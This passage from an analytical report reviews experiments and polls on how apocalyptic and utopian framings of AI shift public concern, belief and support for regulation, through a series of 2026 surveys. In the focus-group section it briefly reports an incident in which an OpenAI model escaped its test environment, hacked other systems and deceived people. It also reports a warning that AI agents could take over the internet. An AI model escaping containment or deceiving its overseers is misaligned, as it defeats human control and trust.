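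Respondents then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked whether AI would cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. They realised that this question might mix up how likely an outcome is with how bad it would be, so in the second study they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. In the third study, they asked all three questions.

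The table shows the effect of the existential headlines in points on the rating scale. The last column gives the probability of seeing a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. Researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect.

| What respondents rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
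|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
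| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Doom headlines strengthened people's belief that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently lower concern about immediate harms. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms went up, though only one increase is clearly distinguishable from chance. In every group, respondents rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

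The exception, which is also the largest change in the table, comes from the second study. People who read about extinction thought that immediate harms would have less impact, and the result only just missed the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The third study did not reproduce it. Its published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points either way, which makes a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. In the second study, unlike the third, half the respondents were British, and each respondent rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind instead of all of them.

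If the drop was real, contrast may explain it. A biased hiring program probably seems less serious right after a story about human extinction, even to a reader who thinks it no less likely than before. That effect would be milder than the one the critics describe.

A rating scale also can't fully test the critics' argument, because respondents can rate every harm highly, while newspapers have to choose which harms to put on the front page. In the earlier studies, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people to rank risks and to support or sign a petition for responsible AI, but their article discusses only the ratings. In the University of Zurich's press release on the study, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that talk of long-term dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones. The qualifier is appropriate because the experiments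 do not rule out distraction under other conditions.

Respondents also judged the impact of existential risks to be roughly equal to that of immediate risks. Taken literally, this makes little sense, since human extinction would kill everyone, including people who might otherwise have lost a job. This suggests caution in interpreting such ratings, which may have reflected how seriously people took each subject.

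### Putting a number on extinction

Other researchers have tested whether warnings change people's estimates of the probability of extinction. Georgiadis's *Paper Summary* (2023) describes a study for the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that wants the public to know more about these risks. In the study, 500 Americans and Dutch people read a news article or watched a video about the danger, such as a CNN segment on Hawking's warning. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%, and videos had more effect than articles. The study had no control group, and people who answer the same question before and after a warning can easily guess which way their answer should move.

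*What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (2024), by the research group AI Impacts, reports a more informal poll that found much smaller changes. About 500 Americans estimated how likely advanced AI was to cause extinction or leave humanity substantially disempowered, read one short argument, and then estimated again. The average estimate rose by about 1.3%. About 65% of participants kept the same estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. In a small earlier round, where counterarguments appeared beneath each argument, three times as many people lowered their estimate as raised it.

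The poll also included a dummy argument that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, which suggests that small changes in such estimates are quite noisy.

The argument from expert opinion raised estimates the least, although people who warn about AI rely on it constantly. One reader of the poll suggested that the experts may have sounded reassuring, because the argument gave 5% as an example of what they believe and participants' average estimate was already 24% at the outset.

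### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. He then had a 35-minute conversation with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares anonymous answers that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees gave before and after the event. Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment if companies developed AI largely unimpeded rose from 50% to 70%.

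That increase looks larger than it was. Respondents chose among seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so the median answer's move from 40–60% to the next range, 60–80%, counted as a 20-point increase. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people didn't change their answer. Agreement that reducing the risk should be a global priority had little room to rise, since it started at 93%, and it reached 96%.

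Even without a control group, the event very probably caused the change, since not much else could have happened to these people in about an hour. But the survey can't show how much of the change came from the arguments and how much from a sympathetic crowd or a wish to please a speaker who co-wrote the survey. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If they tended to be unconvinced and left early, the average rise is too high.

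The larger problem is that the audience had chosen to attend a talk with "everyone dies" in the title. Its median estimate before the talk was already 50%, while AI researchers in a 2023 survey gave a median of 5% to a similar question. The Harvard result is therefore a poor guide to how the same talk would affect people who would not have chosen to attend.

Comparisons within the audience are more informative. Among the 15 people who had heard a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate, nobody lowered it, and the mean rose by 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the mean rose by 3 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate and two lowered it, though ten people are too few to conclude much from. All three groups started from similar estimates. The pattern suggests that a warning has the most effect the first few times people hear it. If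 so, its effect on the public should weaken as the argument becomes familiar.

### Jobs and children first, extinction last

A warning that changes someone's estimate of a risk may not lead them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested which warnings about AI would lead people to act, using 18 messages, three on each of six themes. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans each completed 15 rounds in which they saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

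Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle. Messages about inequality and mental health fared worse, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues write for campaigners, and two of the four work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI. The result supports the strategy they recommend, but it isn't simply what they would have wanted to find, because they accept that the risk of extinction is real even though they advise against leading with it.

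The forced choices also show only which messages people prefer, not whether any of them has an effect, because the study had no control group that saw no message. A message that ranked last might still sway people a little, or it might put them off. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single odd one could lower the ranking of the whole theme. This happened to the mental health theme, which included a message about a chatbot that was a good therapist until it made the user doubt reality.

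Trippenbach and colleagues attribute extinction's low ranking partly to numbing. They cite research in which people reminded of their own death become defensive and dismiss the message. They add that people underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to a danger with no precedent in their lives. These explanations are plausible, but their survey did not test them. People may have ranked extinction low simply because they thought it unlikely. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did affect public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the difference to the fact that audiences knew about Hiroshima and many had lived through the Second World War.

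### Vivid stories and real incidents

Other experiments support the idea that people respond to what they can picture. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes a study, led by Tabi Ward, of 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia. Each read a short story about one AI risk, such as deepfakes or biased facial recognition. Every story raised concern, but stories about one identifiable victim raised it more than versions with statistics, apparently because readers found them more vivid. The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed, and it was the only one set in the future. A catastrophe that hasn't happened can therefore move people if the story focuses on one victim, although this is harder to do when the catastrophe would affect all of humanity.

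Deadlines, another common part of apocalyptic framing, may worry people less than intended. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* reports an experiment from March 2024 in which Menon and Zhang told people that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. Those told it was imminent were not significantly more alarmed than those told it was decades away. The experiment concerned jobs, so a deadline for extinction might affect people differently.

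Describing a real incident seems to persuade people more than citing warnings from AI leaders. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, describes two rounds of focus groups in July and August 2026, in which participants turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. The August script instead described an incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and used deception. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Claims that had sounded like fearmongering in July now seemed believable.

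The groups were small and meant to find a message that works, and the firm changed other parts of the script between rounds. Still, the contrast agrees with the AI Impacts poll, in which an appeal to experts also did badly. It also fits the amplification framework's idea of an event as a signal. But describing the incident gave participants new evidence, so their increased worry was a reasonable response and not just an effect of the framing.

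### Belief, worry and action

Doom headlines and talks raise people's estimates of the danger, yet extinction comes last when people choose the most compelling message. These results are mostly compatible, because believing in a danger, worrying about it and being willing to act on it are different things.

Hoes and Gilardi, Georgiadis and the Harvard survey mainly measured beliefs about what AI could do and how likely it is. Warnings change these beliefs, usually by a modest amount. Ward's study measured concern, which rose more when readers could picture a victim. Trippenbach and colleagues were interested in action, but measured only what people found compelling. A person's estimate of the chance of extinction can rise from 10% to 15% without that person planning to do anything about it.

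Voters, too, can think AI threatens humanity without treating it as a priority. Jain (2026) reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% of American voters thought extinction from AI likely, while 6% placed AI among their two most important issues. The title's "don't care" may be unfair, since these voters may not see what they could do. Research on fear appeals, which are messages meant to change behaviour by frightening people, has long considered whether the audience thinks it can do anything about the threat. Voters who fear superintelligence have no step to take as obvious as quitting is for a smoker.

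Talking about job losses does not fully solve this problem either. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about losing work to AI but rarely connected it with politics, and often saw retraining as their own responsibility. People can also support rules without much fear of catastrophe. Participants in the July groups backed all six policies that Engagious tested, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks.

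People generally raise their estimates of the risk after a warning, so there is little evidence that numbing explains what they believe. It could still explain some of the inaction, but so could doubt, helplessness or more pressing worries.

No one knows how long any of these effects last. Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up, and Kestin and Soares measured opinions immediately after the event. Georgiadis did not measure duration either, but cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. How long the effect of a single message lasts may be a poor guide to what happens when people hear warnings every week for years.

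### Journalists, funders and legislators

The critics' best argument is about institutions, so surveys of individuals can't settle it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, concludes that Hoes and Gilardi's result counts against the claim that warnings of doom simply distract individuals from present harms, but leaves open how the warnings affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

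News coverage of one risk can displace coverage of others, as happened during COVID-19. But extinction has taken up far less space in the news than COVID-19 did, according to the 27-country count. Right-wing American outlets wrote more about annihilation than left-wing ones, but Allaham and colleagues found that they covered misinformation about as often, in 20.8% of their articles on harms against 21.6% at left-wing outlets. If extinction were crowding out present harms, the gap would probably be larger, though the outlets differ in so many other ways that this comparison is only weak evidence.

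Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the well-known warnings of 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Extinction drew so little search interest that it can hardly have crowded out the public's attention to present harms.

There is less evidence on funding. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* relies on Grunewald (2023), who found that organisations working on AI ethics continued to receive funding as concern about extinction grew, and that search interest in their subject held steady or rose. In November 2023, five months after the *Nature* editorial, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work focused on present harms. This evidence makes a collapse in those organisations' funding implausible,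 but it doesn't show what they would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction.

Policymakers have also continued to address present harms. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, disinformation and job losses. In 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content. He vetoed the bill aimed at catastrophic risks from the largest models, though the legislature had already spent time on it.

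The critics' best example is the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, where three of the four roundtables on risk covered topics related to existential risk. The paper argues that international meetings naturally take up global dangers, much as climate summits concentrate on warming rather than local air pollution. This is reasonable, but deepfakes and biased software also cross borders, and the choice of agenda helped determine which experts governments listened to.

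Arvind Narayanan, a prominent critic of warnings of doom who argues that AI is a normal technology, said in 2025 that he had been wrong to think such warnings distract individuals and the coalitions that influence policy from present harms. In his view, people worried about extinction and people worried about bias had often benefited from each other's efforts since Biden's executive order on AI, though they were generally unwilling to work together.

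Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that some people who fear extinction have had the opposite worry, that everyday concerns about jobs and surveillance would push existential risk out of legislation altogether. The article suggests that these concerns may instead be what gets existential risk considered. The message that worked best for Engagious started with jobs, children and privacy, then moved on to the Hugging Face incident and raised catastrophe last.

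Worries about catastrophe and about present harms are most likely to compete where they call for different remedies. Testing a powerful model before release can serve both, since the same tests can check for bias and for dangerous abilities. Removing prejudice from a model's training data may reduce discrimination but would do little about a system that pursues its own goals, so a regulator with a small staff would have to choose which problem to address first.

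## Do promises of salvation make people less worried?

Promises about AI could calm people or leave them just as worried but willing to accept the danger. Either reaction could weaken support for regulation, but only the first would show up in a survey about worry.

### Why a promise might calm people

People tend to judge a technology's usefulness and its danger together, although these are separate questions. *The inverse relation between risks and benefits* describes research by Fischhoff and colleagues in which people rated nuclear power and motorcycles as very risky and of little benefit, and vaccinations and antibiotics as the reverse. Alhakami and Slovic found that this pattern depended on how strongly people liked or disliked each hazard. Finucane and colleagues confirmed the link and named it the affect heuristic. People using this heuristic base both judgments on their general feeling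 about a technology.

Praising a technology's benefits may make it seem safer even without any evidence about its safety. Alhakami and Slovic had preliminary data showing this effect, according to *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*. But the link between perceived benefits and perceived risks is usually weak. *Risk, Benefit, and Moderators of the Affect Heuristic in a Widespread Unlawful Activity*, a study of illegal file-sharing, reports that Finucane and colleagues found an average correlation of −0.12 across many activities. At that strength, people's views of the benefits account for between 1% and 2% of the variation in their views of the risks, so a promise could make people much more hopeful while barely reducing their fears.

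A promise can also make caution look harmful. If AI will cure cancer in 2035, a law that delays the cure by a year means that people die of cancer who could have been saved. This argument is sound if the forecast is correct, and it can persuade even someone who thinks AI is dangerous. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), an analysis of texts by AI executives, finds that they present an almost utopian future as both desirable and inevitable. It argues that this framing justifies huge investment and can make calls for caution look "anti-progress". But if that future is inevitable, caution can't prevent it, so the claim of inevitability weakens the case against caution.

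### Why it might frighten them instead

A machine that can abolish disease has to be extremely powerful, and people may notice its power more than the cure. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, tested reactions to such power in four pilot studies, each with 331 to 374 British participants. They wanted to know whether people assume a more intelligent AI is also more moral, but they also asked participants to rate how trustworthy and how dangerous it seemed on seven-point scales.

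| What participants read about the AI | Compared with | Trust | Danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| It will soon be far more intelligent than any human | AI that won't match humans | +0.54 | +1.03 |
| It identified a promising vaccine in minutes | The same AI failing at this task | +1.53 | −0.32 |
| It became "super intelligent" | Ratings before the change | −0.18 | +0.83 |
| It became a superintelligent autonomous agent | Ratings before the change | +0.42 | +0.89 |

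Claims of great intelligence made AI seem more dangerous every time, except when they were paired with the promise of a vaccine. Even then, perceived danger fell only slightly, and by the Bayesian measure that Myers and Everett used, the data were about equally compatible with a fall and with no change. Trust rose much more than perceived danger fell. But the comparison exaggerates the effect of the promise, because the other group read about an AI that invented proteins that don't exist, so part of the difference in trust comes from one AI working and the other failing.

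The vaccine story is the closest of these to a salvation framing. Myers and Everett were interested only in intelligence, so they treated the good outcome as a possible flaw in the test and removed it from later studies. That outcome is the most useful part for understanding the effect of promises. People seem to react differently to "it will cure this disease" and "it will be cleverer than all of us", and actual salvation framings, including Amodei's, often contain both.

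Across nine studies with 3,895 participants, Myers and Everett found that people tend to think a more intelligent AI is also more moral. This belief could make claims that AI will be vastly powerful reassuring, but in the pilot studies it was too weak to cancel out the fear. Participants who read that AI would soon surpass humans still expected it to be less moral than the average person.

Some hopeful stories about AI worry people from the start. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (2020) describes a British survey by Cave and colleagues about eight common AI narratives. Most of them drew more concern than excitement. Four were hopes, such as a longer or easier life, so at least one hope must have worried people more than it excited them.

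### A sentence of hope against a sentence of doom

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two framings in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (*Science Communication*, 2021). They surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020, well before ChatGPT. Everyone read a definition of AI. One group then read that some people say AI can "solve many of the world's problems", and another read that some people say it "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both statements and a fourth read neither.

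Average support for AI, on a scale from 0 to 4, was 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence, 2.41 among those who read the alarming one and 2.50 among those who read neither. The hopeful and alarming groups differed significantly from each other, by about a sixth of a standard deviation, but neither differed significantly from the group that read no framing. People who read both sentences averaged 2.55, close to the average for those who read neither.

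Bingaman and colleagues also showed some participants pictures. The pictures had no clear effect on their own, but support was highest (2.70) when the hopeful sentence appeared with images of the assistants Siri and Alexa, and lowest (2.22) when the alarming sentence appeared with images of villainous film robots. This fits the idea that familiarity reassures people, but with sixteen combinations of text and image, the gap between the highest and lowest will be partly due to chance.

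One sentence is very little exposure, and people normally hear such claims repeatedly. A later survey by Brewer and others found that Americans used both framings when they talked about AI, and that people who followed technology news were more likely to mention them. But people who already have strong views on AI may also read more about it.

### Saving energy and using it up

*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment with a much larger dose of framing. Of 2,142 Americans, some read a hopeful paragraph about AI and the environment, some read an alarming one, and a control group read nothing. The hopeful paragraph said that AI could cut energy use in American buildings by about 8% by 2050, and that it could cut their carbon emissions by up to 90% if combined with efficiency policies and cleaner power.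 The alarming paragraph warned that putting AI into every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland.

The table gives the difference from the control group on scales that run from −100 to +100. "Unclear" marks results that were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Outcome | Hopeful text | Alarming text |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will be good for the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
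| Belief that AI will be good for humanity | +1.8 (unclear) | −10.5 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | −4.2 (unclear) | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI-run heating and cooling | +15.4 | −6.3 |
| Expected use of chatbots | −0.6 (unclear) | −9.3 |
| Preference for an AI thermostat | +11.2 | +2.3 (unclear) |

The hopeful text made people much more optimistic about AI and the environment, but barely changed their view of what AI would do to humanity. The alarming text affected both. Its effect may have been broader because it was about AI in general, with ChatGPT as its example, while the hopeful text was mostly about buildings, as Brodeur and colleagues point out. So the result is weak evidence that fear naturally spreads from one topic to another more than hope does.

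The effects on support for regulation also differed. The abstract reports that the hopeful text lowered support, but that result could easily be chance. Brodeur and colleagues used a one-sided test, which is easier to pass, because they had predicted the direction of each effect. Even on that test, the hopeful text's effect was not significant. The alarming text's effect was, though it would have narrowly missed significance on an ordinary two-sided test. Both changes were small. Support for stricter rules averaged about 42 in the control group and stayed well above zero whatever people read.

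The hopeful text had a much clearer effect on subsidies. People who had read about AI saving energy in buildings wanted the government to pay for this use of AI. They also became more willing to buy a chatbot subscription, though this has little to do with energy use in buildings. The text did not make them clearly less willing to restrain AI. It made little difference whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist.

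### Is fear stronger than hope?

In Bingaman's experiment, the alarming and hopeful framings had equally weak effects. In Brodeur's, the alarming text had about 1.4 times the effect of the hopeful one on beliefs about the environment, but the hopeful text had the larger effect on the subsidy and thermostat measures. Among these experiments, only the vaccine study directly measured whether promises lower the perceived danger of AI, and the fall it found was small and doubtful. By comparison, alarming messages have raised perceived danger fairly reliably, as in Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments.

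Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested frightening articles about AI but no hopeful ones. After reading a packet of articles about catastrophic risks from AI, 97 Americans took a markedly worse view of its impact on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The questions about testing were different before and after the reading, which may explain some of the drop in confidence. The other 718 participants read neutral explanations of AI, and it hardly mattered whether these described the systems in human terms. This suggests that what a text claims about AI has more effect than whether it describes AI in human terms.

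Even if promises changed how risky AI seems, the effect on regulation might be limited. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that people who see AI as more of a risk than an opportunity more strongly prefer rules that put safety ahead of innovation. But *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that this view of AI depends strongly on how useful people find it and how much they engage with it. Support for legal rules depended largely on whether people thought existing regulation went far enough. These findings are correlations. If they reflect causes, getting help from a chatbot with everyday tasks may change people's views of AI more than reading promises that it will end disease.

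Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed 1,330 Americans for *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* and found that concern about AI also varied with people's trust in science and with whether they favoured precaution or unrestricted innovation. They defined trust in science to include the belief that science can overcome almost any problem. People who already believe this are presumably the most receptive to a promise of salvation, but they may also have the least worry for it to reduce.

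### Nobody has tested salvation itself

These experiments described ordinary benefits, such as an 8% cut in energy use or a new vaccine, which fall far short of ending scarcity or death. Bingaman's phrase "many of the world's problems" is broad enough, but it is half a sentence with no detail. No published experiment seems to have randomly given some people a utopian or godlike description of AI and others a plain one. A researcher could do this fairly cheaply, for example by giving one group a passage from Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* and another the same forecasts in the style of a technical report.

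In *God-like robots*, Spatola and Urbanska (2020) asked participants to rate various beings on positive and negative attitudes. The ratings of AI and robots resembled those of divine beings, while the ratings of humans were closer to those of animals. In a second experiment, participants recognised religious words faster than neutral ones after a hidden prompt about either gods or machines. Spatola and Urbanska note that people tend to both fear gods and be drawn to them, so calling AI a god could increase both reactions.

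Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked more than 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 to complete the phrase "AI is like". About 1% compared it to a god, and the share grew over the period. These people trusted AI more than other respondents did and were more willing to use it, even after adjustment for age, gender, race and existing AI use. But people may choose flattering comparisons because they already trust AI. The comparison could also be critical, as when one respondent described a deity that had the data to make large decisions but lacked the empathy to make them fairly.

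*Research suggests thinking about God makes people more likely to trust AI* (2023) reports work by Karataş and a colleague in which thinking about God made people more open to recommendations from AI. This is the nearest thing to a religious experiment, but it changed what people were thinking about and not how AI was described, so it doesn't show what happens when a company describes its product as a god.

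### Promises that work on funders

A promise can have large effects without reassuring the public, because investors, companies and ministries act on it. Sociologists who study technological expectations describe a typical sequence, which Harro van Lente called the promise-requirement cycle. Researchers promise a result to win support. Once funders accept the promise, the researchers have to deliver, and rivals who don't want to fall behind have to attempt the same thing. For example, Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at regular intervals, became true partly because chip companies planned around it, expecting their competitors to do the same.

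The same commitment makes disappointment more damaging. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) notes that talk of AI's possibilities has accompanied the field throughout its history, though the field produced no usable breakthroughs in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told the British research council that AI had not produced the major impact its supporters had promised, and Britain cut funding for AI research. The field has since succeeded on an enormous scale, so funders can lose faith too early as well as too late. These experiments didn't test whether failed promises about AI also make the public more fearful, or just bored.

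American policy shows how far government and public opinion can diverge. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026), a report for the Institute for Family Studies (IFS), a conservative think tank, describes an order by President Trump that told officials to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework for AI. One of those officials, David Sacks, was an investor in AI. IFS, which wants stricter rules, also surveyed almost 6,200 Americans and found that most supported robust regulation and that concern was growing rapidly. The order had other motives besides hope about AI, including competition with China, but if AI companies' promises helped to produce it, they did so without first persuading voters.

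## Did public concern rise with the warnings of 2026?

Survey experiments give people one text on one day. In September 2026, people inside the AI companies publicly warned of human extinction, and national news organisations carried the warnings to far more people than any experiment could reach. Researchers could not assign a control group that would not see the warnings, so the evidence of their effects comes from opinion polls.

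### Five days in September

Jacob Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He announced his resignation on 8 September, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic researcher resigns, warns the AI race could end in human extinction* (2026). He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", Hall reports in *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher still at Anthropic, replied that he agreed. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%.

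On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. He warned that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months, according to Berkowitz's *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026). Sam Altman and Elon Musk quickly agreed with him. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. President Trump did not endorse a slowdown, and The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown, in call echoed by rivals* quotes him blaming "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns.

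These warnings had many of the defining features of an apocalyptic framing, including deadlines of ten years and six months. But Hubinger's odds were also new evidence of what insiders believe, so even a clear jump in polled concern would have combined the effects of the framing and the news.

### The polls in order

The magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Jain reported that 27% thought extinction from AI was likely and 6% placed AI among their top two issues.

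Pew asks the milder question of whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Pew Research Center's *Young adults' worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) reports that in a survey on 22–28 June, ten weeks before Coxon resigned, young adults' worry was still growing and their excitement had dropped.

In mid-September, Politico published a poll in which about two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Landymore (2026) covered the same poll for Futurism under the title *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*. That title goes well beyond the result, since people who see a moderate risk need not be terrified, and "now" implies a comparison with an earlier poll.

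CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) followed on 18 September and found that most Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people.

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC polled 2,140 adults between 24 and 28 September. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, report that 64% described the pace of AI development as "too fast", 27% as "about right" and 8% as "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

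Quinnipiac University Poll released *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September, after three weeks of warnings about machines escaping control. It found that 73% of Americans were very (38%) or somewhat (35%) concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. When asked which worried them more, however, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Asked what AI companies should do, 47% wanted them to slow down and 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety.

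British concerns in late October were more ordinary. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* describes worries about privacy and trust in particular. Half of Britons were using AI every week.

### How the wording changes the number

The Argument's poll found that 27% of respondents thought extinction was likely, and Quinnipiac's later poll found that 73% were concerned about it. Because the polls asked different questions, the gap between them doesn't show that fear of extinction rose over the summer.

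People can worry about an event they don't expect to happen, as they do when they insure a house against fire. If Hubinger put the odds of extinction at, say, 15%, he would presumably tell Quinnipiac that he was very concerned, but he would have to tell The Argument that extinction was not likely. Both answers would be honest, yet he would count as worried in one poll and unworried in the other.

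If the two polls had reached the same people and nobody had changed their mind in between, at least 46% (73 minus 27) would have been concerned about the danger without thinking extinction likely. The difference between "concerned" and "likely" explains only part of this gap. Quinnipiac asked about systems that "could potentially threaten" survival, which is a much weaker claim than that humanity will go extinct. It also surveyed all adults, not only registered voters.

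Differences in question wording can produce very different figures for concern. In February and March 2026, the polling company YouGov found that 41% of Americans were concerned that "a technology" would cause the end of the human race. Logically, this figure should include everyone who feared that AI would do it. About half a year later, the share who worried that AI "could potentially threaten" survival was 32 points higher. Some of the difference may be a real rise in fear, but a much more plausible explanation is that many people who worry about a potential threat from AI don't worry that any technology "will cause" the end of the human race.

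"Likely" isn't a fixed standard either. In 2023, YouGov listed nine possible causes of human extinction, and 44% of Americans rated AI as at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity. In the same survey, 70% said this of nuclear weapons and 25% of an alien invasion, so some respondents evidently use "somewhat likely" for anything they can imagine happening. The Argument's much lower figure for AI three years later, 27%, therefore doesn't show that people had calmed down. The question's format also affects the answers. When YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) asked people to pick up to three of the likeliest causes, 55% picked nuclear war.

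Polls on the pace of AI don't reliably show whether opinion changed between February and September, because the pollsters asked different questions. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a survey from February, 63% said "too quickly". The AP-NORC figure for September was 64%, which suggests that opinion barely moved. However, Pew offered a "not sure" option, which 16% chose, and AP-NORC did not. Excluding those respondents would raise Pew's figure to 75%, which would suggest that concern about pace fell during a month of warnings.

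### The same question, asked again

Only repeated questions can reliably show a change in concern. Quinnipiac asked the same question about AI's harm and good in its March and September polls, both titled *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Gallup (2026), working with Bentley University, has asked a similar question since 2023. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares answers from 2023 and 2026 about the end of humanity.

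| What respondents said | Pollster | Results |
|---|---|---|
| AI will do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives | Quinnipiac | 44% (April 2025), 55% (March 2026), 53% (September 2026) |
| AI does more harm than good | Gallup | 40% (2023), 31% (2025), 39% (2026) |
| AI will reduce job opportunities | Quinnipiac | 56% (April 2025), 70% (March 2026) |
| They are concerned about AI ending humanity (liberals) | YouGov | 42% (2023), 61% (2026) |
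| They are concerned about AI ending humanity (conservatives) | YouGov | 45% (2023), 44% (2026) |

Concern rose, but much of the rise came before September. Quinnipiac's measure of expected harm went up 11 points in the year to March 2026, then stayed roughly level through the warnings. Quinnipiac calls the September result "little changed". The March poll had a margin of error of 3.3 points, and if September's was similar, a real increase of more than about three points is unlikely. Semafor was already reporting Gallup's increase in July, so it also came too early for Coxon or Amodei to have caused it.

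However, Quinnipiac asked about daily life, and someone who has just come to fear extinction within ten years may still expect AI to be useful day to day, so the flat result can't rule out a rise in fear of catastrophe. YouGov's conclusions that month suggest some rise. One American article is titled *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). A British one, *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, came out after what it calls "a series of warnings" that week. Events in September most likely made some people more afraid of a catastrophe without changing what they expected from AI in their own lives. These polls can't establish how many people changed their minds, or for how long.

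The longer series are also a problem for the idea that warnings steadily build concern. Gallup's figure fell by nine points between 2023 and 2025, although the extinction statement came out in 2023 and its signatories kept speaking publicly. In 2026 the figure only returned to its 2023 level. MarketingProfs reports a YouGov survey from late 2024 in which 36% of Americans were concerned that AI might end the human race, a lower share than among either liberals or conservatives in 2023.

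### Liberals moved and conservatives did not

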